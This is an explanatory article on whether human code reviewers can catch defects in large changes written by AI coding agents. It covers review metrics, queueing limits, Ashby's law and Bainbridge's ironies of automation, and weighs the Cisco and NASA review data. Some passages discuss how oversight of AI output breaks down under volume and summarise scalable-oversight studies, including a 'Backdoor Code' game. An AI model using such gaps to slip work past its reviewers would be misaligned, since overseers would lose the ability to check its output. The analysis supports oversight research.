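# Human Code Review and the Detection of Defects in Large AI-Generated Changes

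## How code review works and how its success is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before it joins the shared codebase. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks about anything unclear, and then accepts the change or sends it back. Code review is routine in large software companies and open-source projects. It developed when people wrote the code, and at the speed people write. AI systems called coding agents can now write, test and submit large changes with little human involvement. It is hard to measure what share of the defects in such a change a human reviewer still catches, because outside an experiment nobody knows how many defects the change contained.

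### From submission to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates discounts. The developer works on a branch, a copy kept separate from the main code, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes how a pull request on that hosting platform gathers the author's description, the discussion, the results of automated checks and the diff. The reviewer mostly reads the diff, which shows the lines the author removed and added, with a little of the surrounding code. A reviewer who wants to know what else in the shop relies on the discount calculation has to look outside the diff.

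Automated checks usually run before anyone reviews the change. They build the program, run its tests and flag breaches of style. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), which draws on interviews with Google developers and the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes, reports that a failed check at Google stops the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it. The reviewer then attaches comments to particular lines, and the author answers them or uploads a new version. When nothing is outstanding, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Over 80% of Google's changes went through at most one round of revision.

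A GitHub reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. A request for changes blocks merging only if the repository has a rule that makes it do so, and owners and administrators can merge without an approving review, as GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains. An approval in a data set therefore records a reviewer's decision under one project's rules, not how much of the diff the reviewer read.

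After the merge, the new discount code goes out to customers. If it gives some of them negative prices, the team can fix it with another change or revert it by merging a change that undoes the first one. The error is an escaped defect because it was in the reviewed change but was found only after the merge.

### Inspection at IBM and review today

Systematic code review was originally much more laborious than it usually is now. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Michael Fagan described a procedure that IBM projects had used for about three years. A typical inspection team had four people: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, ideally from an unrelated project. The five steps were an overview, individual preparation, the inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. In the meeting, one participant, usually the coder, paraphrased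 the logic aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others listened for errors. The moderator wrote down each error with its type and severity. Participants were not supposed to look for solutions during the meeting, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Fagan also prescribed starting rates for inspecting systems code, of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He limited sessions to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that until they had spent some time on a different activity.

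These inspections took a lot of time. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides on two decades of inspection research, reports that a typical inspection took 20 person-hours for 300 to 350 lines of code, excluding setup and rework, and that many defects still went undiscovered. Lawrence Votta, then one of the main critics of the inspection meeting, found that scheduling wasted 20% of the calendar time of a traditional inspection. He also found that people caught most defects while preparing alone, which Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, treat as one of the findings that made room for lighter methods. Open-source contributors lived in different countries, so they posted changes to mailing lists, and whoever had the time and knowledge replied. Web tools later made this process more orderly. Google had an internal one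 in 2006, and GitHub launched in 2008.

The result is usually called modern code review, which Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), define as review that is informal, uses a software tool and happens regularly. Google's version is among the lightest. In the logs that Sadowski and colleagues studied, the median change had one reviewer and altered 24 lines, far below the ceiling of 200 to 400 lines in a common guideline. The median review took less than four hours from start to finish, without a meeting, and developers spent around three hours a week reviewing other people's code.

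The lighter process made it practical to review nearly every change, which Fagan's process never did. It also dropped most of the record-keeping. At IBM, the moderator had to produce a report within a day listing errors by type and severity, lines inspected and hours spent, and the other inspectors would notice if anyone skipped a branch. A modern tool logs comments and clicks, which mostly don't show whether the reviewer followed every branch, or any of them.

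### What review is for

The sole purpose of an inspection was to find defects. Code review now has other purposes as well, and Google originally adopted it for a different reason. One of the company's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was secondary. Review also made it more likely that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the knowledge stayed when somebody left.

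Of the 873 Microsoft programmers and testers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Another 39% chose what the study calls code improvement, which includes better readability, consistency, the removal of dead code and other changes that make software easier to maintain but not more correct. Smaller groups named teaching and learning, keeping the team aware of changes, or sharing ownership of the code. Managers often mentioned transparency, because they did not want anyone to be able to alter the product "secretly". Transparency in this sense is a form of accountability, since a second person has to sign off on the change before it goes in.

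These purposes make it hard to score review by the bugs it finds. A reviewer who reports no defect in the discount code may still have learned how it works and persuaded the author to use clearer names. Developers in the same survey said that finding defects requires a fuller understanding of the change than any other purpose does, and much fuller than improving code does. A hurried reviewer can therefore do a fair amount of useful work while missing most of the defects.

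### Counting what reviewers catch

Suppose the discount change is 500 lines long and holds 10 defects. The reviewer reads it for two hours and reports 6 of them. The author fixes those 6, and the other 4 escape review.

Suppose a review covers 500 lines in two hours and finds 6 of the 10 defects present. The detection rate, which Fagan called "error detection efficiency", is the share of the defects present that the review finds, in this case 60%. The reading rate is 250 lines an hour. The defect density found is the number of defects reported per thousand lines reviewed, in this case 12.

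A company with good records can calculate the reading rate and the density found. People usually want to know the detection rate, but the density found is an unreliable proxy for it. A density of 12 per thousand lines is also the result when the change has only 6 defects and the reviewer finds them all, or when it has 60 and the reviewer misses 54. If a team's fastest reviews have the lowest density found, the reviewers may have been skimming, or they may have read faster because the code was simple and had few defects.

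Calculating the share of defects that reviewers catch requires knowing how many defects the code contains. In ordinary work nobody knows this total, because a defect that no one has noticed looks the same as correct code. Experimenters get a total by planting defects in a piece of code, then count how many the reviewers report. Even that total can be incomplete, because reviewers sometimes find real defects that nobody planted.

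Fagan dealt with this by waiting to see which errors turned up later. In one of his examples, a COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use revealed any more. Dividing 38 by 46 gives the 82% that Fagan reports. That figure combines the design and code inspections, and its total includes only the errors found by the end of those six months, so any undiscovered errors would lower the percentage.

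Fagan also used the detection rate to estimate how many errors remain after an inspection. If inspections are known to catch 50% of errors and one finds 10, then about 10 remain. The estimate depends on that percentage being accurate. If the true rate were 25%, the same 10 findings would mean that about 30 errors remained.

Studies of everyday review therefore use substitute measures, of which review comments are the easiest to collect. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from Microsoft reviews by hand and found that 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% concerned code improvements. A reviewer who leaves many comments may therefore have found only one bug, or none. A silent approval, meaning one with no written comment from the human reviewer, is just as hard to interpret, because it may follow a careful reading of a clean change or no reading at all. At Google, most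 changes received no comment beyond the approval itself.

Other substitutes come from what happens after the merge. Reverts are simple to count, but teams also revert sound changes (for example, when a launch slips or another system isn't ready), and they patch many faulty ones without reverting them. Researchers also trace bug fixes to the earlier change that last touched the repaired lines, and attribute the bug to that change. This works badly when the bug is an omission, because there is no old line to trace. About half the errors found in the Aetna inspections were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. Incident reports cover the defects that did enough harm to prompt an investigation. CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, cover only security flaws that somebody found and chose to report. All of these take time to accumulate, so recent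 code tends to look less defective than it is.

Another weakness of post-merge counts is that they include the defects reviewers miss but not the ones they catch. This matters a lot when the kind or quantity of incoming code changes, because the count can rise even if reviewers are just as effective as before. For example, a reviewer who detects 60% of defects will miss 4 in a change that contains 10 and 8 in a change that contains 20.

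### How an agent's work reaches a reviewer

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and tests code over many steps. According to OpenAI's *Codex web*, Codex can read, edit and run code and work on several tasks at once in the background. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot cloud agent gets a temporary computing environment for each task. It explores the repository, edits the code on a branch and runs the tests, and it can then open a pull request. An agent-authored pull request is one that an agent wrote wholly or mostly, whoever submits it.

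The last clause of that definition accounts for agents that run on a developer's own machine. The developer works with the agent in an editor or a terminal, watches some or all of the work, and then types something like "create a pr", the wording Anthropic suggests for its agent Claude Code. The agent normally submits the pull request through the developer's account. Unless the agent leaves a signature in the text, the pull request looks like any other from that developer, and a researcher who counts agents' pull requests by account name will miss it.

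Other agents work without the developer watching. A developer can assign Copilot an issue (a written report of a bug or a wanted feature), and the agent opens a pull request and asks that developer to review it. Anthropic's Claude takes requests in Slack, a workplace chat program. It opens a draft pull request under its own GitHub identity, and the draft appears in the requester's review queue, according to Anthropic's *How GitHub prompts work*. Copilot can also start on a schedule or in response to an event, in which case no one may have asked for that particular change.

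When someone asked for the change, the obvious reviewer is the person who wrote the prompt. Whether that person can be the only reviewer depends on the repository. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of whoever asked GitHub's own agent, Copilot, for the change does not count either, and someone else must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The Copilot rule has no effect in repositories that require no approvals, and it does not cover other agents. When Claude opens a pull request under its own identity, the requester is not formally the author, so the ban on approving one's own work does not obviously apply. Anthropic recommends branch protection rules, GitHub settings that restrict who may merge, and warns that Claude "can lose track of" an instruction in the prompt. Since September 2026,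 a repository can also count an AI reviewer's approval toward the required number, though the option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

When the prompter is the only reader, the reading is only partly a review in the usual sense. Like any reviewer, the prompter did not write the code and has to work out what it does. But the prompter also chose and worded the task. If that person misunderstood how the shop's discounts are supposed to combine, the agent may implement the misunderstanding, and the prompter will see nothing wrong in the diff, whereas a colleague might have asked about it. There is also no second person who learns how the discount code works or shares responsibility for accepting it.

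## Theory: why a fixed reading speed limits oversight

A team has limited time for reading code, whether the reader is the prompter or a colleague. Suppose the online shop has six reviewers who each read for one hour a day at 400 lines an hour, or 2,400 lines a day in total. If developers and their agents submit 30 changes of 200 lines each day, the reviewers receive 6,000 lines. If they keep to their speed and read everything, they fall behind by 3,600 lines a day, and after 20 working days the backlog would take 30 days to read. To clear the queue daily, they would have to read 1,000 lines an hour. If they keep to their speed and the team merges everything anyway, 60% of the lines go unread. They could also read faster and still leave some lines unread, for example 40% at 600 lines an hour.

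The assumed hour a day is more than the three hours a week that Google's developers spent on review. The reading speed is also an assumption, and the next section gives measured rates. At 150 lines an hour, Fagan's starting rate for inspection meetings, the same six people reading separately would cover 15% of the incoming code.

The team could spend more hours reading, but it would need 15 a day instead of 6. It could also have AI review the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized company where managers ordered staff to double their output with AI. The review load rose accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review.

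*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. For the shop, V is 30, L is half an hour and C is 6 hours.

More accurate agents would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose 20% of the 30 changes contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. They catch 3.6 errors a day and miss 2.4. Then the agents improve, so that only 10% of changes contain an error, but the volume triples to 90 changes and the hurried reviewers catch only 30% of the errors. They now catch 2.7 errors a day and miss 6.3. A team that counts only caught errors would see the number fall and might conclude that the code had improved.

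Naito also proves that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, regardless of the initial slack. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. But Naito limits the argument to fields such as patent examination and peer review, where anyone may submit and no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct. Software only partly fits this description. Many open-source projects accept changes from anyone, but a company can tell its own developers to run fewer agents, and machines can check much of what makes code correct.

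### Waiting time near capacity

Delays become serious well before a team runs out of hours. Changes arrive irregularly and some take much longer to read than others, so a queue forms even when there is enough reviewing time on average. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, arrivals at random times, and reading times that follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long). The average wait before a review starts is then

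W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average time to review one change and ρ is the load, meaning the share of the available reviewing time that the incoming work takes up. If S is half an hour, the wait is half an hour at 50% load, 2 hours at 80% and 9.5 hours at 95%. These are hours of reviewing time. For somebody who reviews for one hour a day, 9.5 hours is nearly two working weeks.

At 100% load the queue has no stable length. Several reviewers sharing one queue can shorten the waits, but the average wait still grows without limit as the load approaches their combined capacity. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the multi-reviewer formula to the approvals that agents request from people. The shop's load is 250%, far outside the range of either formula. Both formulas are relevant to a team that is still keeping up with its reviews and takes on a little more work.

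Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add the repair work that comes back to the team when an error escapes. In their example, a task takes an hour on average by hand and 51 minutes with AI. Every AI-assisted task needs half an hour of checking, and in 15% of cases a missed error leads to a repair averaging more than two hours. These repairs delay every task waiting behind them. At an arrival rate of 0.5 tasks an hour, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual team is busy enough that the average time saved per task matters more than the long repairs.

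The same model includes a reviewer who can choose what to check. Time spent on one change delays all the others, so the reviewer does better to skip changes whose chance of containing an error is below some threshold. When the queue is longer, each review holds up more changes, so the threshold rises. In one example, a shift towards riskier work raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, and the reviewer then passes a change with a 30% chance of an error without checking it. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from a real team. They also assume that reviewers can judge risk from a quick look, which may be difficult if an agent's faulty code is as tidy as its correct code. Still, reviewers who skim under pressure are not necessarily careless, because skimming can be the least harmful policy for the team given the queue.

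### Ashby's law applied to review

Some writers on AI oversight appeal to a more general limit, the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Variety is the number of distinguishable possibilities. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derived the law from a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that no column contains the same outcome twice. Then, if the table has r rows and c columns, the regulator cannot hold the number of different outcomes below r/c. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least three outcomes remain. If V stands for variety measured in logarithms, the law is

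V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

A regulator can therefore reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety allows. The law is a theorem about tables, so no experiment can refute it, but a particular situation may not meet its conditions.

In code review, the disturbances would be the faults a change might contain, the regulator would be the reviewer, and the outcome would be the state of the main code afterwards. Code review does not meet the condition about columns, because a reviewer can reject a change, and rejection leaves the main code as it was, whichever fault the change contained. Reviewers therefore do not need as many responses as there are possible faults. Ashby allowed for repeated outcomes with an extra term that weakens the limit. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary, treats a similar term as buffering.

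Ashby's other formulation, that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication, fits review better. Rejecting every change would keep out the faults, but it would also keep out the sound changes. To accept the sound changes and reject the faulty ones, a reviewer needs information that distinguishes them. A reviewer who has neither read a line nor seen any other evidence about it must respond in the same way whatever the line contains. The law does not determine how many lines an hour a person can judge.

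*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds a distinction between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will do under the constraints it faces. Only effective variety counts towards control. For example, an engineer who could find a rounding error in the discount code in an afternoon may have only ten minutes, and if that is too short to find it, the ability is not part of their effective variety.

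Ashby also considered what to do when the regulator is too small for its task. One can accept lower standards, enlarge the regulator or build a machine to do the regulating. One may also find that the disturbances are constrained, so fewer different things can go wrong than first seemed.

### Reading less by compressing what must be judged

Constraints are common in software, and they are the main reason to doubt that reviewers must read every line agents write. Suppose the shop's specification states that no combination of discounts may bring a price below zero, and a test tries the new code on 100,000 random baskets. To check that requirement, the reviewer can judge one sentence and a short test instead of following the arithmetic through 200 lines. A type system, which makes the compiler reject code that (say) adds a price to a date, rules out a class of faults in every change without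 anyone reading the code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) recommends specifications partly because they should reduce the amount of code that agents generate and its defect density. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for governing companies' AI agents, describes a similar division of labour, in which machines handle the variety of cases while people set the boundaries and answer for the consequences.

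Anything that condenses a change for a reviewer, such as a compiler check, a test suite or a summary, must itself be checked. Naito raises this objection to using AI to verify AI, arguing that a person who approves work because an unverified checker passed it has certified something that nobody reviewed. The objection is more serious the more often the checking has to be repeated. Thousands of people use the same compiler, so the effort of getting it right serves every later change. An old, well-tried test suite has some of the same advantage. New tests that an agent writes for its own code need checking each time, because an agent that misunderstood how discounts combine can write a test that enforces the misunderstanding. An agent's summary of its change saves the least work, because checking it fully requires reading the code.

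Partial checks may still be very useful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses formal protocols in which a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim, because an algorithm does the rest of the verifying. When a person does the verifying, reliability depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If those rates were 20% and 10%, a false claim would pass one check at most 30% of the time, and all three of three independent checks less than 3% of the time. But independence is doubtful, since a reviewer who misreads the specification once will probably misread it again.

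### Bainbridge on monitoring and practice

Moving people from writing to checking also changes the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined this change in industrial plants and on flight decks, where automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Some plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Some reviewers likewise approve code without noticing what it does.

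Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. It also requires knowing the current state of the plant, and manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had gained their skills as manual operators before becoming monitors, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

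Human operators also struggle to check a machine that does the job better than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A computer can decide faster and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

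A reviewer can reread a diff, run the code or come back the next day, so neither the half-hour limit nor the point about real time applies directly to code review. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, but a long review queue creates that pressure. The need for a current picture transfers better, because the reviewer of an agent's discount code has to work out why each branch exists, which someone who wrote the code by hand would already know.

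*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. This is evidence about how people acquire the skills that review requires, but it doesn't show whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

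Bainbridge argued that an operator can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. For a coding agent, that would presumably mean submitting smaller changes more slowly, which would give up part of the speed that makes agents attractive.

### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

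AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, but use the term for two different difficulties. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as supervising models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both difficulties, citing the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

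In code review the two can occur separately. Five thousand lines of plain code can defeat a reviewer who would have judged any one of them correctly. Twenty lines of cryptography can defeat the same reviewer with a free week. Bartolucci and Vivo's model has room for both. The probability that an undetected error remains after r hours of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−κr)

where p0 is the probability with no review, κ is the reviewer's skill at verification, and p∞ is the part that no amount of reading removes. Take 40% for p0, 10% for p∞ and 2 for κ, purely as an illustration. Half an hour of review brings the probability down to 21% and an hour to 14%, but it never falls below 10%. Too much volume cuts r, and greater difficulty raises p∞. Difficulty can also lower κ, since harder code takes longer to check.

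More reviewers or fewer changes can increase the time spent on each change, but they do not change p∞. Work on difficulty has mostly tried to help the judge. Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant on two question-answering tasks, and these people did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of an AI model argue opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The accuracy of non-expert human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

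Human judges did not improve when a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares this setup to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own description of its change is in much the same position. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, since the experimenters assigned the model the wrong answer half the time.

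Helping the judge may also work less well as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones through a chain of intermediate models. At a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale (used to rate chess players), oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10.0% in a game called Backdoor Code. These were contests between AI systems, so the figures are not detection rates for human reviewers.

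Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such large volumes.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The capacity calculation is bookkeeping, so it cannot be wrong in itself, but it does indicate where to look. If the lines submitted rise and the hours of human review don't, then waiting times, reading speed or the share of unread code must rise. A company that reports more changes and no extra delay needs to show what happened to the other two. The claims about human behaviour are less certain, and data could contradict them:

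- Detection rates should fall as people read faster or take on larger changes. If reviewers at 1,000 lines an hour caught as many planted defects as reviewers at 400, most of the worry about volume would disappear.
- Waits should lengthen disproportionately in teams that were already near capacity, and reviewers there should check fewer of the changes that look safe. More of the escaped defects should then come from those changes.
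- Strong tests and types should soften the effect of volume. The defects that still escape should cluster where those checks do not reach, for example in requirements that the prompter or the agent misunderstood.
- People who mostly supervise agents should become worse at finding defects unaided, if Bainbridge's point about practice holds for code. Testing this means following the same reviewers over time.
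- Extra time should recover the defects that reviewers missed because of volume, and few of those they missed because the code was too hard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a suitable test: feed known failures and past cases into the approval queue, and compare what people catch under normal load with an assessment made with enough time and resources. Bainbridge's warning applies if the planted failures are too frequent, because operators stop trusting a system whose failure rate someone has raised artificially.

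## Industrial records behind the limits on change size and reading speed

The shop's reviewers read 400 lines an hour, which is within the usual guidelines. Guides to code review often advise taking on no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. A reviewer following that advice would need at least five sittings to read an agent's 2,000-line change. The numbers come from a study of one product team at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells code review software.

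### The Cisco study

The team made MeetingPlace, a system for audio and video conferences. According to *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a SmartBear article on AgileConnection, 50 developers on three continents spent ten months reviewing every change before it entered version control. They used SmartBear's tool Code Collaborator, which recorded the lines under review, the hours spent and the defects logged. The study covered about 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. That averages 1,280 lines a review, more than three times the maximum SmartBear later recommended.

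The tool's defect log was unreliable, so SmartBear drew 300 reviews at random, read the discussion in each, and counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect. Conley, who read the full chapter on the study with some suspicion, quotes the main results in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. The reviews found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of the reviews found none, so about 117 of the 300 found any.

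The size limit comes from a chart that plots the density of defects found against the number of lines under review. The density dropped steeply above 200 lines. The chart's caption in SmartBear's 2010 white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* describes the density as "almost zero after 400".

The limit on reading speed comes from a similar chart, which plots defect density against reading rate. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found an above-average density of defects, while above 450 lines an hour the density was below average in 87% of cases. SmartBear concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code.

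The time limit has less support. SmartBear's article derives it from the other two rules, arguing that if nobody should review more than 400 lines, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer who obeys both rules needs *at least* an hour for 400 lines, and could spend two hours at 200 lines an hour. The article also appeals to general knowledge that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes, and in the full chapter Conley mentions a sharp drop after about an hour.

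SmartBear's commercial interest shows most clearly in another claim, that reviews in its tool found as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time. By the study's own account, nobody formally inspected the MeetingPlace code for comparison. SmartBear has also advertised the "World's Largest Case Study" alongside a Cisco manager's endorsement of the product. In *Code Inspection Book*, a favourable book review, Ganssle (2006) says the sales talk is confined to the last chapter. The size and speed charts may well be accurate, but SmartBear's inferences from them are questionable.

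### From density found to detection rate

SmartBear treats the density found as a measure of "review effectiveness". Its argument is that if two reviewers read the same code and one finds more defects, that reviewer was more effective. This is right, but it depends on the code being the same. At Cisco, the 100-line reviews and the 1,000-line reviews covered different code. The relation between the quantities is

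density found = density present × detection rate

If reviewers find fewer defects per line in large changes, this shows that they catch a smaller share of the defects only if large changes contain as many defects per line as small ones. The Cisco records do not show whether they do.

Simple arithmetic can produce the same curve. If every review reported 3 defects, the density found would be 30 per thousand lines for a 100-line change and 3 per thousand for a 1,000-line change, regardless of how many defects each contained. Chance adds to the effect. A 20-line review has a density of 0 if it finds no defects and at least 50 per thousand if it finds any. The highest points on such a chart will therefore nearly always be small reviews, even if every line is equally likely to draw a report.

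Large changes also tend to differ in kind from small ones. If a developer at the online shop renames a function that 300 files use, the diff is huge but has few places where a bug could occur, while a 15-line edit to how discounts are rounded may have several. SmartBear allows for some of this variation by telling readers to expect at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, SmartBear's founder Jason Cohen added that reviewers of risky code log more defects because they are "calling out every little thing". If small changes more often touch risky code, their defect density will be higher partly because reviewers are fussier about them.

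Another problem with the chart of reading speed is that defects slow reviewers down. Two changes of 300 lines might each take half an hour to read. One has no defects, so its reviewer covers 600 lines an hour. The other has 6 defects, and its reviewer spends four minutes describing each, so the review takes 54 minutes, a rate of 333 lines an hour. Both reviewers found every defect, yet the slower review has a density of 20 defects per thousand lines and the faster one has a density of zero. A chart of many such reviews would appear to show that slow reading finds more defects.

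SmartBear's findings are also hard to reconcile with one another. The number of defects found per line equals defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour. Conley reports that the study saw no clear relation between the size of a change and the reading rate, and quotes its statement that the number of defects found per hour was constant "regardless of external factors". If neither rate varied with size, defects found per line could not have fallen with size, yet the study reports that they did. The claim that defects per hour were constant is probably the weak one. It is based on 94% of reviews finding fewer than 20 defects an hour, which shows an upper limit rather than a constant rate, and most of the sampled reviews found no defects.

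SmartBear recognized that a low defect density could mean cleaner code rather than poor reviewing. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and those reviews found barely any defects. SmartBear considered whether the notes had lulled reviewers, but after reading a sample of discussions it concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley found the lulling explanation more convincing and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which the study does not report. SmartBear does not describe a similar check of whether low density in large changes meant cleaner code.

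The size rule could still be right, because reviewers probably did miss more defects in Cisco's large changes. A defect density near zero above 400 lines would be surprising in ordinary handwritten code, and it seems unlikely that nearly all of the large changes were renames. But the charts don't show how many more defects reviewers missed, or establish a limit at 200 or 400 lines. They also compare different changes, whereas the advice is to split a change. The study did not test whether ten reviews of 100 lines find more defects than one review of the same 1,000 lines. Experiments with planted defects are better suited to these questions because every participant can read the same code.

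SmartBear's white paper says that reviewers who follow the rules on size and time will get a "70-90% yield", meaning that they would find 7 to 9 of every 10 defects. It gives no data or source for this detection rate. The figure does not appear in SmartBear's 2006 article, and no one could have calculated it from the Cisco records without a count of the defects that reviewers missed. The white paper defines defect density as the number found, "not how many there are".

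### Session length in NASA's records

NASA has better records on how long people can usefully review, although they concern formal inspections. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) covers 2,529 inspections from 81 projects, including inspections of requirements, designs and test plans as well as code. NASA's guidance, like Fagan's, limited meetings to two hours. The 644 inspections that kept to this limit averaged 7.1 defects found, and the 36 that ran longer averaged 23.6.

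Shull and Seaman were suspicious of this result and cleaned the data. Some NASA centres had recorded a meeting's length as the combined hours of everyone present, and other entries ran to 50 hours, probably because a team had spread one inspection over several meetings. After they corrected the first error and removed meeting lengths above four hours, longer inspections still found more defects, both in total and per page, but fewer per hour of effort.

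The NASA data show no visible support for the two-hour rule where one would most expect it, but this doesn't mean that people stay sharp after two hours. Defects lengthen meetings, just as they slow down a reader, so a meeting with 25 defects to discuss will run longer than a meeting with 5. Some of the long entries that remained may also have been two short meetings added together. Detecting fatigue would require knowing when in the session each defect came up, and the data include only totals for whole sessions.

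The evidence on speed was mixed. In inspections before 1995, teams that stayed within the recommended number of pages an hour found an average of 15.6 defects, compared with 7.4 for other teams. In later inspections, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. There were only 157 later inspections, compared with 470 earlier ones, so a modest effect may have gone undetected, but the large earlier advantage had disappeared.

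### What counts as a defect

The Cisco study counted any change that the review prompted as a defect, which covers much more than bugs. Its size and speed charts therefore combine reports of wrong prices with reports of unclear names. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that he counts all lines in a file, including comments, because reviewers often find a problem in a comment or ask for a better one.

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) set out to measure what share of typical review findings are bugs. They classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, counting anything that the review team agreed was a departure from quality. About 75% did not affect the visible behaviour of the software. They call these evolvability defects because they make code harder to understand or modify.

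Older industrial records also show that most defects found in inspections are evolvability defects. In the inspections that Siy and Votta studied, 18% of the findings were faults that would cause a failure, 60% were evolvability defects and 22% were false alarms. Excluding the false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the findings. O'Neill reported a share of 85% from more than 3,000 inspections, though Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that the description of the method is vague.

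If the Cisco reviews had a similar mixture, only about 8 of their 32 defects per thousand lines would have affected what the software did. The lower defect density in larger changes could then be largely due to fewer remarks about style and structure. A reviewer facing 1,000 lines might well stop mentioning awkward names and concentrate on logic, which would sharply reduce the defect density but might not reduce the number of bugs found. No published result from the study separates the two kinds of defect.

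Evolvability defects are still worth finding. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues that compared two systems with the same functionality, one less well structured than the other. Adding a feature to the less well structured system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. But a review that finds mostly such defects protects less against failures than one might expect from the total number of defects found.

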